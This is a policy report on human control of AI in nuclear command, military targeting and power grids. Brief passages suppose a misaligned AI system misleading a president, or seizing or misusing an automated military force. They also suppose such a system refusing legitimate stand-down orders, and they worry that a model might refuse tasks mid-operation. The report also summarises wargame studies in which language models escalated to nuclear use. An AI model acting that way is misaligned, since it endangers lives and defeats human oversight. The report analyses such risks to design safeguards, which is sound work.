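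The red line agrees with the table on nuclear launches. It could be much stricter on market halts and payments, since a person would have to act each time. How much stricter depends on what counts as an "advanced" model or a "large-scale" service, which The Future Society does not define. The red line presumably still allows an ordinary relay, but it would ban an AI system in the control room from charging a battery as strictly as from blacking out a district. A looser version, which would "strictly limit or prohibit" autonomous control in finance, energy and water, could let AI systems act within caps or take actions that people can reverse.

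The proposal does not limit AI recommendations, although an operator may follow a bad one. Participants discussing weapons raised the related problem that an inspector can hardly tell whether a person reviewed a decision or just approved it automatically. They also expected some governments to resist the infrastructure limit, because adopting AI slowly there can cause large economic and social harm.

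### The case against fixed lists

A fixed list goes out of date. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the infrastructure rules will apply more than six years later. If the trend METR measured in 2026 continues, the length of task that AI agents can complete will double more than four times during the latest 16-month postponement alone. Annex III also covers only the uses it lists, so a dangerous use that nobody foresaw is left out until the Commission adds it. Before adding a use, the Commission must consider how independently the system acts and how easily people can reverse the outcome, which are close to two of the five tests. But it assesses a whole class of uses at once, so it cannot account for conditions at a particular moment, such as one utility's lines being nearly full on a hot afternoon.

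Lists also handle cumulative effects badly. No sensible legislator would list a single air conditioner, so a list would not cover a million of them switching on together, even though that could strain the power grid.

The five tests also have a weakness, because the company applying them will often be the one that saves money by automating. A manager under pressure to cut staff may conclude that nearly every mistake is reversible. A flat ban leaves less to argue about, because an inspector can check whether an AI system has any connection to a launch mechanism without having to agree with anyone on how likely a mistake is.

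This suggests keeping a fixed list for the few decisions, such as a nuclear launch, where the answer would be the same in any circumstances. An organisation can sort the rest with the tests if it writes down its reasons and has someone outside the operating team check them. It would need to sort them again whenever it changes the AI model or the equipment, and after every near miss. The Future Society likewise expects incidents to show where new red lines are needed. For example, a utility might discover in a heatwave that its neighbouring lines trip after one minute, when its list assumed ten.

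## Keeping people in charge of nuclear launch decisions

Seven of the nine governments with nuclear weapons, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised that people will decide whether to use them, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Most of these promises concern only the final decision. By the time a president makes it, officers and computers have already concluded that an attack is under way, estimated its size and prepared the possible responses. An error in any of those steps can lead a careful person to give a disastrous order.

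### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the sensors, people and links that warn of an attack and carry launch orders. In the United States, infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile minutes later. Officers at a warning centre judge whether the attack is real and report how confident they are. If the threat looks serious, commanders join an emergency conference and bring in the president, who hears a summary and prepared options.

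A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take less than half that. The US president may therefore have only a few minutes to decide whether to launch. To give an order, the president reads out a code that proves their identity. A command centre then sends an encrypted message to the launch crews, who check it against their own codes before turning their keys.

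| Link | Automated now | What AI could add | What a person there can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites and radars find and track objects | Telling missiles from other objects, spotting faulty sensors | A warning from a sensor they know to be faulty |
| Assessment | Software combines tracks and predicts where missiles will land | Comparing a launch with earlier ones, merging more sources | A false alarm, by reporting low confidence |
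| Emergency conference | Secure links connect the participants | Summaries of events and of the enemy's likely intentions | A rush to judgement, by asking for a second source |
| Options | Planners use software and prepared war plans | New options, with predictions of their results | An option that they think reckless or illegal |
| Order | Very little | A recommendation, or the order itself | The launch, by declining to order it |
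| Authentication | Encryption and code checks | Detection of forged messages and intruders | A message whose codes do not match |
| Crew action | Computers store targets and run the launch sequence | Little that crews need | The launch, by refusing, though crews train to obey valid orders |

A rule that a person must make the final decision covers only the launch order, not the information behind it. Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data and mistakes an unusual pattern for 200 missiles. The president hears that an attack is almost certain and that there are seven minutes left to decide. The president still decides, so nobody has broken the rule, but nothing in the briefing would reveal the mistake. An intruder who fed the system false data could produce the same briefing, and so could a misaligned system.

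The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) describes how AI could influence a launch decision even if every government kept it out of the launch command. Officials would use AI to quickly gather material for briefing a leader, and automation bias could keep them from questioning that material.

Nor does the rule restrain an American president who is determined to launch, since the order needs nobody else's consent.

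### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, falsely showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Commanders held an emergency conference. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles and called off the alarm.

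In June 1980 a faulty computer chip, worth less than a dollar, put the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but the numbers on the screens kept changing and differed between command centres, and the sensors showed no missiles.

Both times, people had enough time to catch the error by checking data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. An AI system that merged all the sensor data into one clear picture could make such checks harder, unless officers could still see the separate reports.

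The best-known false alarm happened in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. A satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the system because it had only recently entered service. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket engines.

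Petrov's case shows that a person can draw on knowledge that nobody has programmed into a warning system, such as what a real attack would probably look like. It does not prove that he prevented a nuclear war, because he had no authority to launch and his superiors might have rejected the warning themselves.

One case also cannot show how often people make such judgements correctly. Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even, and thought that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the warning on. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have done equally well that night. That officer's weakness would not show in the historical record, because there has not yet been a real attack for them to miss.

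### Perimeter and the case for automated response

The Soviet Union also prepared for a real attack that killed its leaders before they could respond. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, stayed inactive until senior officials switched it on in a crisis. It would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether it could still reach the military leadership. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, it would give launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the rest of the arsenal as they flew over the country.

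People who worked on Perimeter have said that its designers considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The version they built left the final launch decision to officers in a bunker, without requiring the leadership's involvement at that point. The system may have made an accidental war less likely, since leaders who were confident that retaliation would follow their deaths had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. However, the officers would have had little information besides Perimeter's own signals on which to base their decision.

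In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States build an AI-based system to carry out a response the president had chosen in advance. They warned that faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to recognise an attack, decide and give an order. One possible benefit of such a system has some experimental support. Work by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), found that automation may make a nuclear threat more credible, because people have less power to back down.

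Critics replied that such a system could have turned the 1979 false alarm into a war. An enemy or a terrorist group might also learn how to set it off. The United States already keeps submarines at sea that can retaliate after an attack on the mainland, so its president does not have to respond within minutes.

The critics of automated launch have the better argument when a country's weapons can survive a first strike. Automation makes a threat more credible only to the extent that people cannot stop the launch, which also keeps them from stopping one triggered by a false alarm. The case for automation is stronger for a country with a small, vulnerable arsenal, but that country could instead protect its weapons, for example by hiding or moving them.

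### AI in early warning

The case for using AI is stronger in early warning, where it could help people avoid mistakes without taking the decision from them. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives several examples. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks by analysing an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or detect readings that suggest a broken sensor.

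The last of these might have helped in 1980. Whether AI would have caught the 1983 error depends on whether its training data included similar reflections, and the most dangerous false alarms are likely to be kinds nobody has seen before.

Even an excellent warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and that the system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm once in 100,000 days, or about 270 years. Over a million days it would give about one true alarm and ten false ones, so any particular alarm would have about a one in eleven chance of being real. An attack is more likely in a severe political crisis, so the same alarm should then worry people more. Agahi notes that AI systems may lack this political and military context. Officers who see fewer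 false alarms may also question the remaining ones less.

The Future of Life Institute suggests that AI could also give leaders more time to think by analysing data faster than people can. But if both sides use the extra speed to act sooner, neither gains anything, and both may have to hand more of the work to machines.

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Depp return to their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. They say that the Pentagon currently gives nuclear uses of AI a low priority, although some work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The commander of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, has made AI sound more important. According to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the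 Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help to interpret large streams of data. These accounts are compatible, since interpreting data is very different from launching a missile, but promises about the final decision do not cover how AI is used to interpret the data.

### Language models in simulated crises

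Several researchers have tested how language models behave when they play or advise leaders in a crisis. The results apply mainly to the options link, because staff may well use a language model to help assess a situation or draft a recommendation, while no government proposes to let one order a launch.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an influential early test that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played military or foreign-policy decision-makers while another model worked out the consequences. All five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues found similar results with 12 newer models in 2025.

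Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 20 of the 21 games (95%).

That figure may be too high. Payne counts every choice above a certain rung as nuclear use, but some of the rungs above it are only threats. In one game, Claude chose one of these threats because it meant "staying below actual nuclear use". All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times a simulated accident turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

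Two of Payne's other findings do not depend on how nuclear use is counted. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical use in only 17% of games without a deadline but in every game with one. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the change. The rules also rewarded escalation, because the player who took the more forceful action usually gained territory. With only 21 games, the study cannot give precise rates.

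*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a scenario where launching was the surest way to win. The models advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. The instructions called the exercise an academic simulation and did not mention civilians. Even when its side was going to win without a nuclear strike, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 runs in English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Translating the instructions into Japanese reduced Sonnet's rate to zero but made little difference to models that nearly always launched.

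In the largest test, Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the half of the scenarios about crisis escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but chose nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea but only 10% when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

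The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The test used single multiple-choice questions and had no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would have been more restrained or more consistent.

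GPT-5.2 took part in the last three of these experiments. It nearly always launched in Touchent's game, almost never chose nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, and behaved differently depending on the deadline in Payne's. The rates evidently depend heavily on test design, so Payne's 95% is not an estimate of how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

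The instability matters more in practice. An officer who asks a model once gets a confident answer, with no sign that asking again might produce the opposite one. Staff who use a model at all should ask it repeatedly, vary the wording and show decision-makers how much the answers differ.

### What the rules say

The official commitments are worded similarly but cover different parts of the decision chain. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon made an unusually broad commitment to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" could include detection and assessment.

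Congress first legislated on the subject in Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. The section says AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three safeguards: the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. These mostly concern the final steps of the launch process. The section allows AI in early warning and strategic communications, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop it. Section 1638 is a statement of policy and sets no penalty.

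In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step. However, the statement covers only that decision, and it does not define human control or include a way for either country to check the other's compliance.

In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution is not binding, and the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against it.

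A legal prohibition may come from the American defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not include a ban on AI choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The bill was still unfinished in October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong limits in it.

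The example of the 200 imaginary missiles would not clearly have broken any of these texts, except perhaps the 2022 promise. A rule for the earlier links in the chain would have to be more specific. The Future of Life Institute proposes that officers have another source to compare with the AI whenever it helps detect threats. It also proposes physically separating the launch command from the computers used for early warning and decision support, so that a fault or an intruder in one could not reach the other. The second source would still be needed because separation would not stop a false warning from misleading the president.

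### Fail-safe reviews

Someone also has to check whether such safeguards work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* recommends fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of nuclear weapons and the systems around them. They are meant to reduce the risk that someone uses a weapon by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authorisation. The United States conducted one around the end of the Cold War, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal 2022.

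According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, earlier reviews assumed that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it, and AI undermines these assumptions. A new review would therefore have to identify every place where AI affects launch decisions, including intelligence analysis and other work outside NC3 itself. Reviewers could then feed an AI warning system the kinds of data that caused the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and see whether officers notice the problem in the time available. They could also run an exercise without the AI system.

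These tests would provide little evidence about failures that nobody has imagined. A review every few years would also be too infrequent for a model that its developer updates every few months. After any significant change, the model should be tested again before officers rely on it.

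## Limiting AI authority in conventional weapons and targeting

Conventional war involves far more decisions than a nuclear launch. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces had struck 5,500 targets after 11 days, according to *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026), which also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that a human always makes the final decision about what to strike. But at this pace of strikes, a person can approve every one and still miss serious mistakes.

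### From finding a target to assessing the strike

The main American targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It began in 2017 as a project to recognise objects in drone video and now combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran up to that point.

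| Step | What software such as Maven can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Mark possible objects in images and other data | Look for what the software missed |
| Identify | Suggest what an object is, using stored intelligence | Check that it is military and that the intelligence is current |
| Select | Rank targets and suggest weapons | Decide which targets serve the commander's plan |
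| Approve | Present the file on a screen | Judge whether the strike is lawful and worth the expected civilian harm |
| Strike | Pass on coordinates, after which a missile steers itself | Give the order to fire |
| Assess | Compare images from before and after | Establish who died and whether the target was the right one |

In a public demonstration, a Pentagon official moved a detected object into a targeting plan with a few clicks and then pressed a bar marked "approve", work that once took hours.

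Maven has no authority to order a strike, but its output influences every step before approval. Air Force Times cites 2024 figures showing that Maven recognised objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has probably improved since.

An early mistake can go unnoticed until an operation is under way. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) relays a CNN account of an analyst who was using AI during the Iran war and wrongly reported that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the error. CNN did not establish how the analyst had used the AI.

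### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 182, most of them children. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, but the Pentagon had not published them by late November. The public account therefore comes mostly from unnamed officials.

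They agree that the data was outdated. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to preliminary findings that The New York Times (2026) reported in March, officers at Central Command worked out the coordinates using old information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. When they did so, the school had been separate from the base for years and had its own website.

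*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays a more detailed Bloomberg investigation. Satellite images showed a dividing wall by 2017 and a playground by 2018. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military database. Before the war, the Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site.

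The role of the software is less clear. Bloomberg's sources said that investigators blamed overreliance on AI, among other causes, and that some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do in this case. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), claimed instead that the Pentagon's targeting platform did contain alerts about old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". If so, the failure was mainly human, as Semafor claims in the title of *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Semafor adds that reviewers who saw only the outdated file would have had little reason to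 doubt it, and that it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images.

These accounts differ on what the software displayed, but in all of them the false record predates the war. Maven's most likely contribution was speed. If a proper check of old intelligence takes two hours per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for the one remaining civilian-harm specialist. Central Command needed more checkers once it could produce a target list in minutes, but it had fewer than before.

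The United States made similar mistakes before it had such tools. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians. It is hard to tell whether AI makes such mistakes more or less common. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or improved accuracy. The investigation compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

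Most of that increase came from the number of strikes. Deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52, but the government had reclassified part of Somalia as an area of active hostilities shortly before Maven arrived, so the figures don't show that the software made any given strike more dangerous. They do show that a more accurate tool could still lead to more deaths if it led to enough additional strikes.

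After the school strike in Minab, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and check planned targets again before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

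The new warnings would be more useful if staff could not click past them. An interlock could block any strike whose file contains no recent image until a named officer records a reason to proceed. It would only need to check the image's date, not its contents.

### What American rules require

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, but the directive does not ban them or require a person to approve each attack.

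The Arms Control Association points out that the phrase has never had a clear definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement even on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The directive is also about weapons, and Maven is not a weapon. A cruise missile that flies to coordinates chosen by an officer is at most semi-autonomous. The strike on Minab could therefore have met every requirement for human control of the missile itself.

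President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive so that AI respects the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026). The deadline fell on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version or what it would say about human judgement.

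The Pentagon's wider AI policy points towards fewer restrictions. Its strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. However, the defence act for fiscal 2026 gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Pentagon's legal analysis.

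The Senate committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would set out in more detail what human judgement requires. An operator would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control through a fail-safe, and would need enough monitoring data to do so. The system would also have to record the data and logic behind its selection of targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The House of Representatives' version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

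Such records would help investigators reconstruct a mistake like the one in Minab, but an officer would not learn from them in time that a file was out of date. Senator Gillibrand's separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), addresses this problem more directly. It covers software that recommends targets as well as weapons that attack them. A named person would need training in how the system fails, access to the reasons for its output and the "practical ability" to pause it. The main loophole is that the bill requires access to the reasons only as far as technically feasible, and the reasons behind a large model's output are often hard to extract.

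These rules will do little without people to enforce them. Congress's watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects do not always follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The Senate bill would assign the testing of autonomous systems to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

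### The military case for autonomy

Armed forces have good reasons, including jamming, to want weapons that can act without a person. In Ukraine, both sides block the radio signals between drones and their pilots, often just before the drone reaches its target. A drone that depends on its pilot will then usually miss, but one that can keep following the vehicle its pilot selected may still hit it. This reduces human control only slightly, because the pilot has already chosen the target. Letting a drone look for its own target after it loses contact reduces control much more, since nobody can call it off if the target turns out to be a bus.

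Defence against missiles leaves even less time. If a missile travelling at 900 metres per second appears over a ship's horizon 27 kilometres away, the crew has 30 seconds to detect it, identify it and shoot it down. For more than 40 years, warships have carried guns that can do this automatically. Directive 3000.09 exempts some of these defences from its special review if an operator supervises them and they protect a crewed ship or base against objects rather than people. This kind of limit is sensible because it confines the machine to a small area and a narrow class of targets.

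Leaving the decision to people does not always prevent mistakes in such conditions. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and killed all 290 people aboard. Automation has also failed, as in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq misidentified two allied aircraft as enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

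Autonomous weapons can also save soldiers' lives by replacing them in dangerous tasks, such as clearing a minefield or attacking a trench. However, leaders may start wars more readily if they expect few casualties on their own side.

The case is weaker when the only gain is more strikes. According to O'Connor, Cooper told the White House by July 2026 that American forces had nearly run out of designated targets in Iran, yet the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Taking a few extra minutes to check a building would often do an army little harm, since the building will still be there, but the same delay could let a mobile missile launcher escape.

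### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The AI company Anthropic tried to limit military uses of its models through its contract. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can exclude its products from defence work.

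Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that it should be free to refuse to sell them for that purpose. It also argued that the government was punishing it for its views. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use the models this way, but that the law and military commanders, not a private company, should decide how the military uses a tool it has bought.

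The government also argued on security grounds that a company that can alter its model, or make it refuse a task, might disable it during an operation. Pirate Wires reports that an update crippled AI systems at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and that this added to the administration's fears about who controls the technology.

The courts have so far disagreed. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, accepting that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).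 The ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Whatever the courts decide, a supplier's limits are a weak safeguard on their own. The Pentagon can turn to another company, and already uses models from Google and xAI. Voters also can't remove a company's managers for setting the wrong limits. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit too when the main rule requires only "appropriate" human judgement. A clearer law would settle much of the argument, because it would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

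The security risk and the limit on use can also be handled separately. The Pentagon could run a fixed copy of a model on its own computers and approve every update, while the contract still ruled out certain uses. Anthropic could then sue over a breach but could not switch the model off, and it would find breaches harder to detect.

### Single points of failure

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes a danger that would remain even if every autonomous weapon worked exactly as ordered. Each level of an army breaks its orders into smaller ones for the level below, so an order to take an island becomes, several levels down, an order to steer one ship to certain coordinates. The system depends on obedience, but soldiers keep a little room for judgement. They may question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse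 one that is plainly unlawful, so a corrupt order from the top does not automatically reach every weapon.

Soldiers can refuse orders, and replacing them with obedient machines removes that obstacle. The US Air Force is developing drones that follow the commands of a single crewed aircraft, and each drone replaces a pilot who might have refused. The next step is a lead drone that receives a broad order, such as suppressing the air defences in one area, and divides the work among a swarm. If armies keep automating successive levels of command, one person could end up commanding a network of machines that carries out any order.

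A foreign hacker, an insider planning a coup, or a misaligned AI system in the chain of command could take control of the whole force by gaining control of the top of that network. Torges argues that the risk grows long before automation is complete, because it depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over any one controller. If a single controller directs the whole force, the attacker has a 10% chance of seizing the force. If ten controllers each direct a tenth of the force and the attacker needs six of them, the chance falls to about one in 6,800, provided the attempts succeed or fail independently. If all ten run the same software with the same flaw, one method may work on all of them, and the chance rises back towards 10%.

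Human refusal is an uncertain protection, since soldiers have often joined coups and obeyed unlawful orders. But the possibility of refusal makes a large plot harder to carry out and keep secret.

Torges proposes three safeguards, adapted from how nuclear states protect their weapons. One, *integrity of command*, means the force acts only on genuine orders. Encryption can prove who sent an order, and stronger security can protect the systems that carry it. These measures work against a hacker who forges orders, but not against a harmful order from the real commander.

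*Containment* limits how much of the force any one person or machine can control. In the example, it means keeping ten controllers instead of one and giving them different software. This makes the force more expensive and less coordinated, but a hacked or misaligned controller can misuse only part of it.

*Soundness of command* checks the order itself. A second person might have to agree before a large part of the force can move, or lower-level machines might reject orders that fail a narrow test, such as one for legality. Of these safeguards, only this one works against a commander who has legitimate authority and intends to abuse it.

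Commanders have reason to welcome the other two, which protect their control from hackers and faulty machines. But soundness of command restricts the commanders themselves, and usually can't be introduced without their agreement. Even nuclear forces apply it unevenly. American launch crews work in pairs, but the president can give the order alone.

Commanders can also object on practical grounds. A second approval takes time, and an enemy might learn to trigger refusals, for instance by making a tank column look like a convoy of ambulances. A machine that judges the legality of its orders has a kind of authority over its commander, and a misaligned system could use it to refuse a legitimate order to stop. Orders to stand down would therefore have to be exempt from the test for refusal, because the machine should always obey them.

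Requiring a second person's consent raises fewer of these problems if the rule applies only to large or unusual orders. A legislature could require consent for any order that commits more than a set share of the autonomous force or sends the force into action inside the country. A ship could still defend itself against a missile without a second person's consent.

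## Limiting AI control of power grids and other physical infrastructure

Generators on a power grid must produce electricity at almost the instant customers use it, because even a grid with large batteries stores only a little. If generation falls short of demand, the frequency of the alternating current drops below normal, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. A large drop can damage turbines, so automatic equipment cuts off blocks of customers to protect the rest of the system. Voltages and line currents must also stay within limits.

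These jobs have very different deadlines, so grid companies divide control into layers.

| Time available | What happens | What or who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A fraction of a second | Breakers open around a short circuit | Protective relays with fixed settings |
| Seconds | Selected plants raise or lower their output to match demand | Automatic generation control, a program in the control centre |
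| Minutes | Each plant gets a new output target, a process called dispatch | Software that looks for the cheapest safe combination, with operators watching |
| Minutes to hours | Lines go in or out of service, spare plants start, some customers lose power | Operators |

The first two layers have worked automatically for decades, and computers do most of the calculation in the third. In these three layers, a limit on AI authority mostly stops AI from replacing simpler machines, while in the last layer it mainly keeps decisions with people.

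### Where grids use machine learning

Forecasting is the best-established use. Utility Dive (2026) reports that utilities use machine learning to forecast weather and demand. Dispatch software relies on these forecasts, so a bad forecast can leave too few power plants running.

AI tools that advise operators are newer. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, says such tools can give operators recommendations in real time. Language models are also starting to interpret alarms. In April 2026, EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, presented a tool that answers typed questions about alarms and operating data (EPRI 2026). Choi's *Control Room of the Future* describes a US national laboratory's similar tool, which runs on local computers rather than over the internet.

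In closed-loop control, a model's output goes straight to the equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies, gives only small, local examples of this. Some modern controllers run a lightweight model that balances loads or keeps a machine in a known safe state. Language models are mostly used on the business side, often with data exported from the plant.

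### The North American blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, some of them for four days. No AI was involved, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) shows how operators can lose control of a grid even when they still have full authority over it.

Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software stalled in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. The screens could still show valid data, but the system gave no warning that its alarms had failed, so nobody knew to search for trouble by hand. A backup computer took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. At 15:08 the computer staff restarted the main machine and thought they had solved the problem. The alarms were still not working, but the staff did not ask the operators about them.

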